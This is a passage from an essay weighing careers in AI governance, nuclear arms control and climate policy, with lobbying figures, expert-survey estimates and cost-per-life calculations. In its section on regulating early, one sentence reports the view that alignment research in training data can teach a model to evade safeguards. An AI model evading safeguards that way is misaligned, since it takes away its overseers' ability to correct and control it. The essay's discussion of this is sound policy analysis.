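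Policy staff and people who can build a reliable test need separate counts, because doubling the number of policy staff doesn't double the number of test builders.

Employing 500 people at $200,000 each would cost about $100 million a year. Public bodies could use a similar amount. Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, would need about $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. Watney expects people to be scarcer than money. The essay is also a recruitment notice, but a funder has little reason to exaggerate how much money is available.

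AI companies spend less on lobbying than people tend to think, though their spending is growing fast. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together reported spending $5.79 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, a record quarter for each. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

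Election spending is far larger. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which favours stricter rules, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Industry money therefore funds both sides. Spending in support of the laws that public-interest groups want counts towards current effort, and spending to oppose those laws counts against tractability.

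### Whether public attention leaves less to do

AI was an obscure subject in American politics until recently. In an NBC poll that Walters cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A CNBC survey found that 52 per cent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

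Attention on this scale could make an extra advocate less useful. Freitas-Groff found that defeated measures return more often when an issue gets a lot of news coverage, so a popular AI law would probably pass eventually without any one campaigner. Extra campaign money may also achieve little. Groups on Public First's side spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, who still lost a New York primary by 39 per cent to 35. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won in the midterms, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

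The opposing argument is that major laws tend to pass in short bursts. Watney points out that the United States created NASA and a defence research agency within about a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and wrote most of its modern biosecurity rules soon after the anthrax attacks of 2001. At such moments, legislators use whatever text is ready. Hatz's review describes a similar period after 1944, when great powers seriously discussed handing nuclear technology to an international body. That attempt failed, so these periods do not always lead to new policy.

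Both arguments can be right, but for different jobs. Suppose public concern raises the chance of a federal safety law from 10 to 60 per cent, and a specialist could improve the draft so that it removes 12 per cent of a risk instead of 10. The improvement removes an expected 0.2 per cent of the risk before the surge in concern and 1.2 per cent after it, six times as much. A campaigner who only wants some law to pass has less room to raise its chances after the surge. The surge therefore favours people who can write definitions, design tests or staff a new agency.

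People who can recognise a bad bill are also useful in AI governance. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours, for its 2019 guide *Working in US AI policy*, that they did good more often by stopping unintentionally harmful policies than by starting good ones. Much of the public anger about AI concerns jobs, electricity and water, and laws that respond to it may do nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Watney also warns that if an idea becomes associated with one party, the other may oppose it for that reason, and the next administration may dismantle whatever the previous one built.

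### The dispute over regulating early

Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, yet thinks most proposed rules are premature. A law passed before anyone understands the technology could address rogue AI when concentration of power is the greater danger. It could also rely on a measure that soon goes out of date, such as the computing power used in training, or create a regulator that interest groups capture to protect jobs. Ball fears that, because of path dependence, early rules could bring about the outcomes they were meant to prevent.

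Expert opinion changes fast enough to make this worrying. Watney recalls that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers favoured including alignment research in models' training data so that the models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because it can teach a model to evade safeguards. A law requiring its inclusion would now be doing harm.

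Winter and Bullock reply in *Radical Optionality* that governments can prepare to regulate AI without regulating it heavily yet. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, teams that can test models, and legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute. These measures take years to put in place, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be unable to respond well.

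Whether to act now or build capacity first depends on how soon the danger arrives. Suppose a strict rule does 10 units of good if it targets the right danger and 8 units of harm if it doesn't, with an even chance of each. Adopting it now is worth 1 unit in expectation. If the government first finds out whether the rule would help, and adopts it only if so, the expected value is 5 units, less whatever the delay destroys. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay destroys less than four-fifths of the rule's benefit. An AI catastrophe before the government finds out could destroy all of it.

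In practice, the two camps agree on a good deal. Ball supports transparency rules, whistleblower protection and biosecurity measures, and backed SB 53 in 2025 after opposing a stronger Californian bill the year before. Ball would also regulate companies by their research spending rather than models by computing power. The camps still disagree mainly about licensing and compulsory testing. Winter and Bullock say their measures would impose negligible burdens on companies, which is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory tests.

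### Racing, state power and exaggerated risks

Safety work could make a race more dangerous. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety raises total risk by encouraging faster deployment of less mature systems. If a new safeguard cut each system's risk by 20 per cent, but developers responded by deploying systems that would be 30 per cent riskier without it, overall risk would rise by 4 per cent. Restrictions might also backfire. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors, and closely matched rivals are especially dangerous in Stafford's model.

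These are good reasons to avoid some policies but weaker reasons to leave the field, because other measures barely affect who is ahead. Stronger security against theft of a model's trained parameters slows rivals without slowing the developer, and two governments can exchange information about accidents while competing. Leads may be short in any case. In a study of the Manhattan Project that Hatz also reviews, Ord found that Soviet spies defeated the project's secrecy, and concluded that an AI project with equally tight security would have little time for safety work before others caught up.

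A government that controls AI releases could also abuse that power. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, at first for the public good and later perhaps to restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentator suspects that officials withdrew Anthropic's models partly to punish a company that had quarrelled with them over military use. Nobody has proved this, and the Center accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

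The usual reply is that the power should be set out in a statute, with published criteria, appeals to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the president. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme that had no statutory basis. But the Commerce Department acted in June under existing export controls, so a president may not need a new law to get a similar result. Recent events support this objection more directly than any of the others. It also means that more kinds of work count as AI governance, since someone who drafts limits on executive power over AI is working on one of the four routes.

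Finally, the risks may be smaller than the field assumes. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that predictions that AI disinformation would disrupt elections failed in both 2024 and 2026. Scientists such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell doubt that AI threatens human survival. Qureshi replies that even a 10 per cent chance of a very rapid transformation would justify preparing for one. That is a fair argument for having some people work on AI, but it does not show that the next recruit should go into AI rather than nuclear policy. Anyone comparing the two has to account for these doubts by assigning a lower probability to the AI risks.

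### Inputs for the yardstick

The table shows the estimated reduction in existential risk from 1,000 extra years of governance work spread over a decade, assuming logarithmic returns. The low column uses a larger workforce because that makes each recruit less valuable.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI this century | 0.4% | 3% | 10% | Published forecasts; the choice of 3% is a judgement |
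| Average governance workforce over the decade | 3,000 | 1,400 | 500 | 500 is the 2025 count; the others are judgements |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling that workforce for a decade | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | Judgement |
| Cut in risk from 1,000 extra years of work | 0.0001 points | 0.006 points | 0.13 points | Calculated |

The central workforce estimate is based on two assumptions, that about 3,000 people work on AI risks and that the share of them in governance is the same as in the 2025 count. Under the central estimates, each of the 25 careers lowers existential risk by about one chance in 420,000. The low and high results each combine three extreme inputs, so both are less likely than any one of those inputs alone.

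Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, the same 1,000 years of work would cut the risk by only 0.0002 percentage points. That is about 0.2 per cent of the risk, which matches the central figure here, so the thirtyfold gap between the two results comes entirely from their use of a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The agreement on tractability is only mildly reassuring, because both figures are judgements.

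The 2 per cent is meant to be net of any harm and of what others would have achieved anyway. An assessor who saw a 70 per cent chance that doubling the workforce removes 5 per cent of the risk, and a 30 per cent chance that it adds 5 per cent, would expect a net reduction of 2 per cent.

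## Appraising nuclear nonproliferation and arms control

Most of the inputs for AI governance were judgements, because the field is young. Nuclear policy has eighty years of history to draw on, as well as a large survey in which experts estimated what particular policies would achieve. The baseline existential risk from nuclear weapons is also much smaller than the risk from AI.

People in the field do three kinds of work. Nonproliferation aims to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, through inspections, export controls, sanctions and promises of protection. Arms control limits the arsenals of states that already have them. Risk reduction tries to prevent an accident, a false alarm or a local battle from leading to a nuclear exchange. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. For example, a treaty that cut the Russian arsenal by a third would do little to prevent false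 alarms from a faulty radar.

### How a nuclear war could affect the far future

Blast, fire and fallout from a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but the largest estimated death tolls come from famine. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that washes smoke out of the air. The soot could stay there for years, dimming the sun and shortening growing seasons. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled harvests and fisheries after wars of different sizes. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

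Xia's team assumed that countries would stop trading food, which makes the famine they project worse. Other modellers dispute how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that a war between India and Pakistan would have a much milder effect on the climate.

Even the larger famine would leave around 3 billion people alive. If 99.9 per cent of humanity died, about 8 million people would remain, roughly the human population before farming began. This is why most estimates, including those from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, put the probability of extinction far below that of catastrophe.

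Humanity could also survive but never recover. The survivors would have to rebuild industry after earlier generations had used up the coal and oil that were easiest to extract, though they would still have libraries, scrap metal and farmland. They could also take a long time to rebuild, since a delay of a thousand years would take up only 0.1 per cent of a million-year future.

A war could also change which institutions and values endure. The countries that suffered least might dominate afterwards, emergency governments might keep their powers, or frightened survivors might accept a permanent world authority. Even a fairly small lasting effect could matter more than the risk of extinction. Suppose a nuclear catastrophe has a 6 per cent chance of happening this century and would make the whole future 5 per cent worse on average. The expected loss is 0.3 per cent of the future's value, which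 is more than the expected loss from a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction. No evidence supports the 5 per cent figure, however, and the change could even be for the better.

### What experts think policy could achieve

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter answering 1 per cent or less and another quarter 18.5 per cent or more.

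Participants didn't think any one conflict dominated the risk. They gave a conflict between Russia and NATO a 26 per cent chance of being the main cause of a catastrophe if one happened, according to an online summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. They divided most of the rest fairly evenly among China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. The median expert saw a 5 per cent chance of serious fighting between Russia and the United States by 2030, which would triple the risk of a catastrophe. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was five times as likely and would roughly double the risk.

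The experts also put the chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030 at 25 per cent, which would raise the risk of catastrophe by half. On these medians, the risk is 7.5 per cent if Iran acquires them and about 4.2 per cent if it does not. Preventing Iran from acquiring them would lower the overall risk by at most about 0.8 percentage points, because part of the difference probably reflects the more hostile world in which Iran would build them.

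For policies, Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only about causal effects. Participants also estimated the chance that governments would adopt each policy, with and without a $500 million grant to a nonprofit campaigning for it. The table gives the experts' median answer first and the superforecasters' second.

| Policy | Cut in risk if adopted | Chance of adoption without the grant | Chance with the grant |
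|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% / 15% | 15% / 10% | 25% / 18% |
| Failsafe reviews, in which each state looks for ways its own systems could cause an unintended launch | 20% / 10% | 15% / 7% | 30% / 10% |
| Risk assessment and limits for AI in nuclear command systems | 20% / 7% | 20% / 9% | 30% / 12% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear-armed states | 10% / 5% | 6.5% / 5% | 10% / 7% |
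| End of the US president's sole authority to order a launch | 10% / 3% | 10% / 4% | 20% / 5% |
| Treaty to stop producing nuclear material for weapons | 9% / 3% | 5% / 5% | 6.5% / 9% |

The median expert thought that all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42 per cent. Experts with longer careers in the field tended to expect smaller reductions.

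*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a smaller study, gives a reason to distrust precise estimates about escalation. In three workshops, 36 experts considered hypothetical crises, each beginning with 25 deaths. For one crisis involving China, their estimates of the chance of an all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Participants also struggled to name practical ways to stop a war from escalating after the first nuclear strike, although their own estimates implied that this would help most. A more practical target was the moment when a state puts its nuclear forces on alert. The estimates implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that an alert would come before a crisis had killed another 100 people, so measures that take effect only once a war is under way would often be too late.

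### What $500 million might buy

We can use the survey to estimate the value of a grant for the crisis communications network. By the experts' medians, the grant would raise the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points, from 15 to 25 per cent. If adopted, the network would remove a quarter of the 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, or 1.25 percentage points. The grant's expected effect is a tenth of that, or 0.125 percentage points. Because a catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people, the grant would save at least 12,500 lives in expectation, for about $40,000 each.

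The superforecasters' median estimates are less favourable. On these estimates, the grant raises the chance of adoption by 8 percentage points and the network removes 15 per cent of a 1 per cent risk, so the grant lowers the risk by 0.012 percentage points. That saves 1,200 lives at about $417,000 each.

Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, because the person with the median estimate of the risk need not have the median estimate of a policy's effect. Williams and colleagues also calculated how many percentage points of risk each participant thought the network would remove. The median was 0.85 points for experts and 0.1 for superforecasters, rather than the 1.25 and 0.15 found by multiplying medians. The median expert thought the grant would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.4, less than the factor of almost 1.7 implied by a rise from 15 to 25 per cent, and the median superforecaster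 thought it would multiply the chance by 1.3. With these figures, the cost per life rises to about $98,000 for experts and $1.7 million for superforecasters.

Using averages could push the result the other way, because some experts put the risk far above 5 per cent.

The choice of policy depends just as much on whose forecasts are used. The experts' median forecasts imply that a grant for failsafe reviews would lower the risk by 0.15 points, more than a grant for the network would. The superforecasters' medians imply that the grant for reviews would achieve only a quarter as much as the one for the network. Yet both groups preferred the network when they ranked the policies for funding directly.

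Williams and colleagues advise against using the survey to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of the benefit comes from preventing wars that kill far more than 10 million people. The size of the war strongly affects the result. The bednets that Greaves and MacAskill use as a benchmark save a life for about $4,000. For the network to match that, the average catastrophe it prevents would have to kill 100 million people using the experts' median estimates, or about a billion using the superforecasters'. Both figures are within the range of death tolls from the famine models.

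### Whether nonproliferation policy has worked

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is one possible reason. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire them, while the five nuclear powers it recognises promise to work towards disarmament.

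Comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members would exaggerate the treaty's effect, because many states joined after deciding they didn't want a bomb. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each state was to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction can only account for motives that researchers can measure, so some of the exaggeration may remain. The treaty also has clear failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

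Sanctions have a poor record against governments that have already committed to a weapons programme. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that this record leaves out their main success, which is deterring governments from starting. After American law began in the 1970s to threaten would-be nuclear states with sanctions, the states that still started programmes tended to depend little on the United States. Those states had the least to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed. If Miller is right, an analyst who counts only imposed sanctions will underestimate how well the policy works.

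Security guarantees also seem to help. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that states under a nuclear power's protection were less likely to seek nuclear weapons of their own. In the 1970s the United States persuaded South Korea to abandon a weapons programme partly by putting their alliance in doubt. But a guarantee can also draw the protector into a war. NATO's promise to defend Poland discourages it from building a bomb, but could also turn a border clash into a war between Russia and NATO.

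Together, these studies suggest that policy probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. They don't show how much one more person working in the field would add today, because governments made most of the largest gains decades ago. Much of the remaining work is keeping the existing system from failing, which may be valuable but is hard to measure.

### Arms control and Iran in 2026

That system is now weaker than it has been for decades. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty had already lost much of its practical value before it expired, since inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in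 2023.

President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a treaty that included China. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have over 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. American and Russian officials agreed in February that talks should begin soon, but the talks still had not begun in late September, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

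The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, and that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it will negotiate. Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three countries, according to Kang. This would be smaller than the network in the survey, which includes every nuclear-armed state, but the proposal makes some version of that policy look more likely than it did in 2024. The summit is weaker evidence of progress, because the median survey participant thought summits between adversaries would not change the risk.

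Using force to stop proliferation can leave inspectors unable to track nuclear material, as happened in Iran. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war on 28 February 2026. Before the first strikes, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Iranian facilities almost daily. By November they could not confirm the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that this is enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriches it further.

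The strikes did damage the programme, and the agency's director general said in October that it had seen no attempt to repair the bombed facilities. But inspectors cannot find the stockpile, and the war has given Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, urged the authorities to discuss leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had not decided to leave (Fakti.bg, *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). If Iran left, other states in the region might reconsider their own membership.

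For someone choosing a career, these events make work in this field more important but less likely to succeed, because there is more to repair and the governments that would have to do it have shown little interest in binding limits.

### A field short of money

Private funding for this work has shrunk. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of its largest funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, has estimated that total philanthropic funding fell from roughly $50 million a year to about $30 million. The lower figure would pay for about 150 people at $200,000 a year each. It is also less than a quarter of what Leading the Future, a single AI campaign group, raised for the 2026 elections.

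The field is far less neglected when we include government work. The US National Nuclear Security Administration alone has spent more than $2 billion a year on nonproliferation, although much of that pays for securing and disposing of dangerous material. Other countries employ diplomats and analysts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs inspectors.

Because private money is scarce, a donor can pay for analysts who would otherwise leave the field, but a graduate who takes one of the few think-tank posts may only displace another capable applicant. Watney expects AI governance to have the opposite problem, with too few suitable people for the money available.

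### Whether outsiders can change what states do

States make the decisions that matter most in this area. Two presidents let New START lapse, and no think tank could have prevented the war on Iran. The survey partly supports this objection. The $500 million grant equals more than sixteen years of philanthropic funding for the whole field, yet the median expert thought the network would have only a one-in-four chance of adoption even with the grant.

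Outsiders have occasionally had a large effect when governments needed a plan quickly. In 1991 researchers at Harvard, with money from the Carnegie Corporation, studied what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar used this work to win support for a programme to secure and dismantle the weapons, and Congress approved it before the end of the year. The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Congress might still have acted later without the Harvard study, but Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan already had to decide what to do with the weapons on their territory.

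Xi's proposal could create a similar need for prepared plans. Some governments have left existing hotlines unanswered in a crisis, so a useful mechanism needs agreed rules on who answers and how leaders can trust what they hear. People outside government could work out those rules in advance. The objection is also weaker for people who join a foreign ministry or an inspectorate, because they would help make the state's decisions.

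### Whether deterrence already works

Another objection is that nuclear weapons keep the peace because no leader would start a war that would destroy their own country. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many superforecasters and experts who gave low estimates cited this record.

The absence of a nuclear catastrophe since 1945 is not enough to show whether the experts or the superforecasters are right about the risk. The experts' estimate of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2045 works out at about 0.24 per cent a year. At that rate, the world had an 82 per cent chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one. At the superforecasters' rate of about 0.05 per cent a year, the chance was only slightly higher, at 96 per cent.

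Confidence in deterrence affects which policies look useful. Some experts believe that stronger arsenals would prevent war better than limits, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaned towards restraint. Eight per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, because it could slow an American response and make deterrence less credible. But no participant thought that the communications network or failsafe reviews would increase the risk. Experts who considered deterrence robust ranked failsafe reviews somewhat higher than those who considered it fragile, which makes sense because deterrence cannot prevent an unintended launch. Someone unsure about deterrence therefore has a reason to prefer risk reduction to deep cuts in arsenals.

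### Inputs for the yardstick

The workforce in the table includes diplomats, officials and inspectors as well as people at private organisations. The central estimate is 10,000 people, who would cost $2 billion a year. Doubling the workforce for a decade would add 100,000 person-years of work. If that raised the chance of governments adopting all six policies by 20 percentage points, and the six together halved the risk, the risk would fall by 10 per cent.

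| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from nuclear weapons this century | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.6% | Published forecasts; the choice of 0.2% is a judgement |
| Chance by 2100 of a nuclear catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 4% | 6% | 8% | Tournament medians and their midpoint |
| Average workforce over the decade | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | Judgement |
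| Share of both risks removed by doubling that workforce for a decade | 2% | 10% | 20% | Judgement |
| Cut in existential risk from 1,000 extra years of work | 0.00001 points | 0.0003 points | 0.006 points | Calculated |
| Expected lives saved by the same work, at 800 million deaths per catastrophe | 4,600 | 69,000 | 600,000 | Calculated |

Under the central estimates, each of the 25 careers lowers existential risk by about one chance in 8.7 million. The last row gives a separate score for readers who also count the lives lost in a war that humanity survives. Its central figure implies a cost of about $2,900 per life saved, slightly less than for bednets, so the case for nuclear work need not depend on the far future. That cost assumes 10 per cent tractability; at 2 per cent, it would be about $14,500.

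The communications network is a direct check on the existential-risk figure. A $500 million grant pays for 2,500 years of work and, by the experts' median estimates, removes 2.5 per cent of the risk up to 2045, or 1 per cent for every 1,000 years of work. If a quarter of the century's 0.2 per cent existential risk falls before 2045, and the network reduces it by the same proportion, the reduction is 0.0005 percentage points per 1,000 years of work. The superforecasters' medians give about 0.0002. Both are close to the central estimate, but participants considered the network one of the best options, so the average project probably achieves less.

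## Appraising climate policy

Climate policy employs far more people than nuclear policy, and its advocates make bolder claims about what it could prevent. Three claims are easy to confuse: that climate change will do great harm this century, that some of the harm will last for millennia, and that it could cause civilisation to collapse for good. The evidence for the first two is strong. The third is far more doubtful, and the area's score for existential risk depends mostly on it.

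### Harm this century

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The UN Environment Programme expects warming to reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from the independent research project Climate Action Tracker, estimates 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. Even if every country met every pledge, including distant net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2°C.

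Heat already kills many people, and harvests will become less reliable. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the four largest maize-producing regions have a 7 per cent chance of losing more than a tenth of production in a given year at 2°C of warming, and an 86 per cent chance at 4°C.

80,000 Hours argues that economic growth will probably outweigh such losses. If growth continues at about 2.5 per cent a year, people will be six times richer in 75 years, and a very pessimistic 30 per cent loss from climate change would still leave them 4.2 times richer. But these figures are global averages, and the poorest farmers near the equator could lose far more than 30 per cent.

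### Harm that lasts for millennia

Some damage will remain even if temperatures fall again. In one model that Kemp and colleagues describe, about 2°C of warming triggers a loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet that a return to today's temperatures does not reverse. Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years* (2026) points out that seas could keep rising and that extinct species would not return.

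The long-term importance of climate damage depends on its size as well as its duration. Suppose higher seas and lost species made life 0.1 per cent worse for 10,000 years. If the future lasts a million years, that would remove 0.001 per cent of its total value, about as much as a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction. If people never adapted and the harm lasted the full million years, the loss would be a hundred times larger. Adaptation seems likely over such a period, since people can move cities inland in a few centuries.

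### Whether warming could end civilisation

80,000 Hours finds nothing in the latest report of the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, to suggest that civilisation will collapse. The worst scenarios in that report involve about 6°C of warming, and most of the Earth would remain habitable even then.

Kemp and colleagues argue that nobody knows enough to dismiss the worst outcomes of climate change, though they do not estimate the probability of collapse. They say researchers have mostly studied modest warming and single hazards, and cite a review in which only 9 per cent of 2,143 papers on climate and health discussed extreme effects or wider crises such as famine and war. They also suggest that several failures could coincide, for example if a food shock brought down weak governments. A damaged climate might also prevent survivors of a nuclear war from recovering.

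Warming could exceed the forecasts too. The best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air raises temperatures by 3°C, but Kemp and colleagues report an 18 per cent chance that the rise is above 4.5°C. At 4.5°C, the forecast of 2.7°C would become about 4°C if warming increased in proportion. The 18 per cent looks high, because the IPCC gives at least a two-thirds chance that the rise from a doubling is between 2.5 and 4°C. Kemp and colleagues also mention simulations in which low clouds break up and add 8°C of warming. This happens at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, nearly three times today's level. Current policies are very unlikely to produce that concentration this century.

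Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie reply in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that scientists already pay too much attention to extreme scenarios. Two scenarios with implausibly high emissions account for about half of scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. On a more plausible high-emissions path, warming reaches 2.1 to 3.5°C and costs roughly 2 to 15 per cent of global output in 2100. Kemp, Xu and colleagues answer in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting mentions of a scenario does not measure how well researchers have studied its risks. They add that models usually stop at 2100, which leaves out later warming.

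Burgess and colleagues are more convincing about emissions, since Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies nearly matches theirs. On consequences, Kemp and colleagues make the better case, because hundreds of papers can use a scenario without any of them tracing how failed harvests would affect banks, borders and armies. This lack of research justifies a wider range of estimates, though it isn't evidence that the danger is large. It also makes research on extreme outcomes a promising niche in an otherwise crowded field.

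Resources, an environmental policy magazine, cites the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of ruining the planet justifies strong climate policy. His argument concerns absolute rather than marginal priority. The magazine also notes that the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away. Later governments will therefore have time to respond, and probably better technology, but they will not be able to restore lost ice sheets.

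### Climate as a risk factor for conflict

Climate change could also contribute to an existential catastrophe by making war more likely. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 specialists how climate had affected armed conflict within countries. The specialists estimated that climate had influenced 3 to 20 per cent of conflict risk over the past century, and considered poverty and weak government more important. They gave a 26 per cent chance that 4°C of warming would substantially increase the risk.

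Civil wars rarely endanger humanity, so the score depends more on relations between nuclear powers. India and Pakistan share the Indus river system, and a drier climate could make disputes over it more dangerous. But when India suspended their water-sharing treaty in April 2025, it was responding to a terrorist attack in Kashmir, not a drought.

In the earlier example with invented figures, a severe confrontation between great powers added 2.45 percentage points to existential risk. If further warming made such a confrontation 3 percentage points more likely, it would add about 0.07 points. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that warming exceeds 5°C, and a 1 per cent chance that civilisation would then collapse permanently. That adds 0.02 points. The total of about 0.09 points is close to Ord's estimate of a 0.1 per cent existential risk from climate change over the next hundred years,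 but the agreement means little because nobody has measured any of these inputs.

### Which money to count

80,000 Hours estimates climate philanthropy at $6–10 billion a year and total climate finance at $1.6 trillion, which is 160 to 270 times as much. Newer figures are higher for both. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024 to limit climate change. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) estimates total climate finance at just over $2 trillion for 2024 and $2.1 trillion for 2025. On the 2024 figures, total climate finance was about 110 to 170 times climate philanthropy.

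Narrower counts of philanthropy give much larger ratios. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) reports $6 billion for 2024, apparently for foundations alone. Total finance is over 330 times that amount. Philanthropy for adapting to a warmer climate is only $870 million a year (Holder, *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m*).

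As before, the tractability estimate has to cover the same spending as the denominator. Most of the $2 trillion of investment pays for things like solar farms and railways, and doubling it would solve much more of the problem than doubling the $15 billion of philanthropy. Suppose doubling investment would solve 30 per cent of the problem and doubling philanthropy only 2 per cent. Each extra billion dollars of philanthropy would then solve about nine times as much as each extra billion of investment. Comparing only the sizes of the two budgets would suggest a factor of more than 130.

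For someone choosing a career in policy, the best denominator is the number of people already working on climate policy, but no good count exists. If half of the $15 billion went to policy staff at $200,000 each, it would fund 37,500 people. Adding officials in ministries and regulators might bring the total to 100,000, about 70 times the central estimate for AI governance.

### Openings in a crowded field

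Innovation policy can cut emissions more abroad than at home. A country that produces 2 per cent of the world's emissions can cut the global total by at most 2 per cent by reducing its own. If its subsidies make a technology so cheap that all other countries cut their emissions by 3 per cent, the global total falls by almost 3 per cent. Germany did something like this from 2000 by guaranteeing payments for solar power, which helped to create a mass market for panels. Solar is now cheaper than fossil fuels in many places, and Mail & Guardian reports that capacity has grown seven times faster since 2015 than the UN projected.

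Other technologies may never follow that path. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about both clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* reports that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes, but only 12 projects have so far succeeded in capturing carbon from the air and storing it underground. Early policy work on such a technology will therefore probably achieve nothing, but has a small chance of achieving a great deal.

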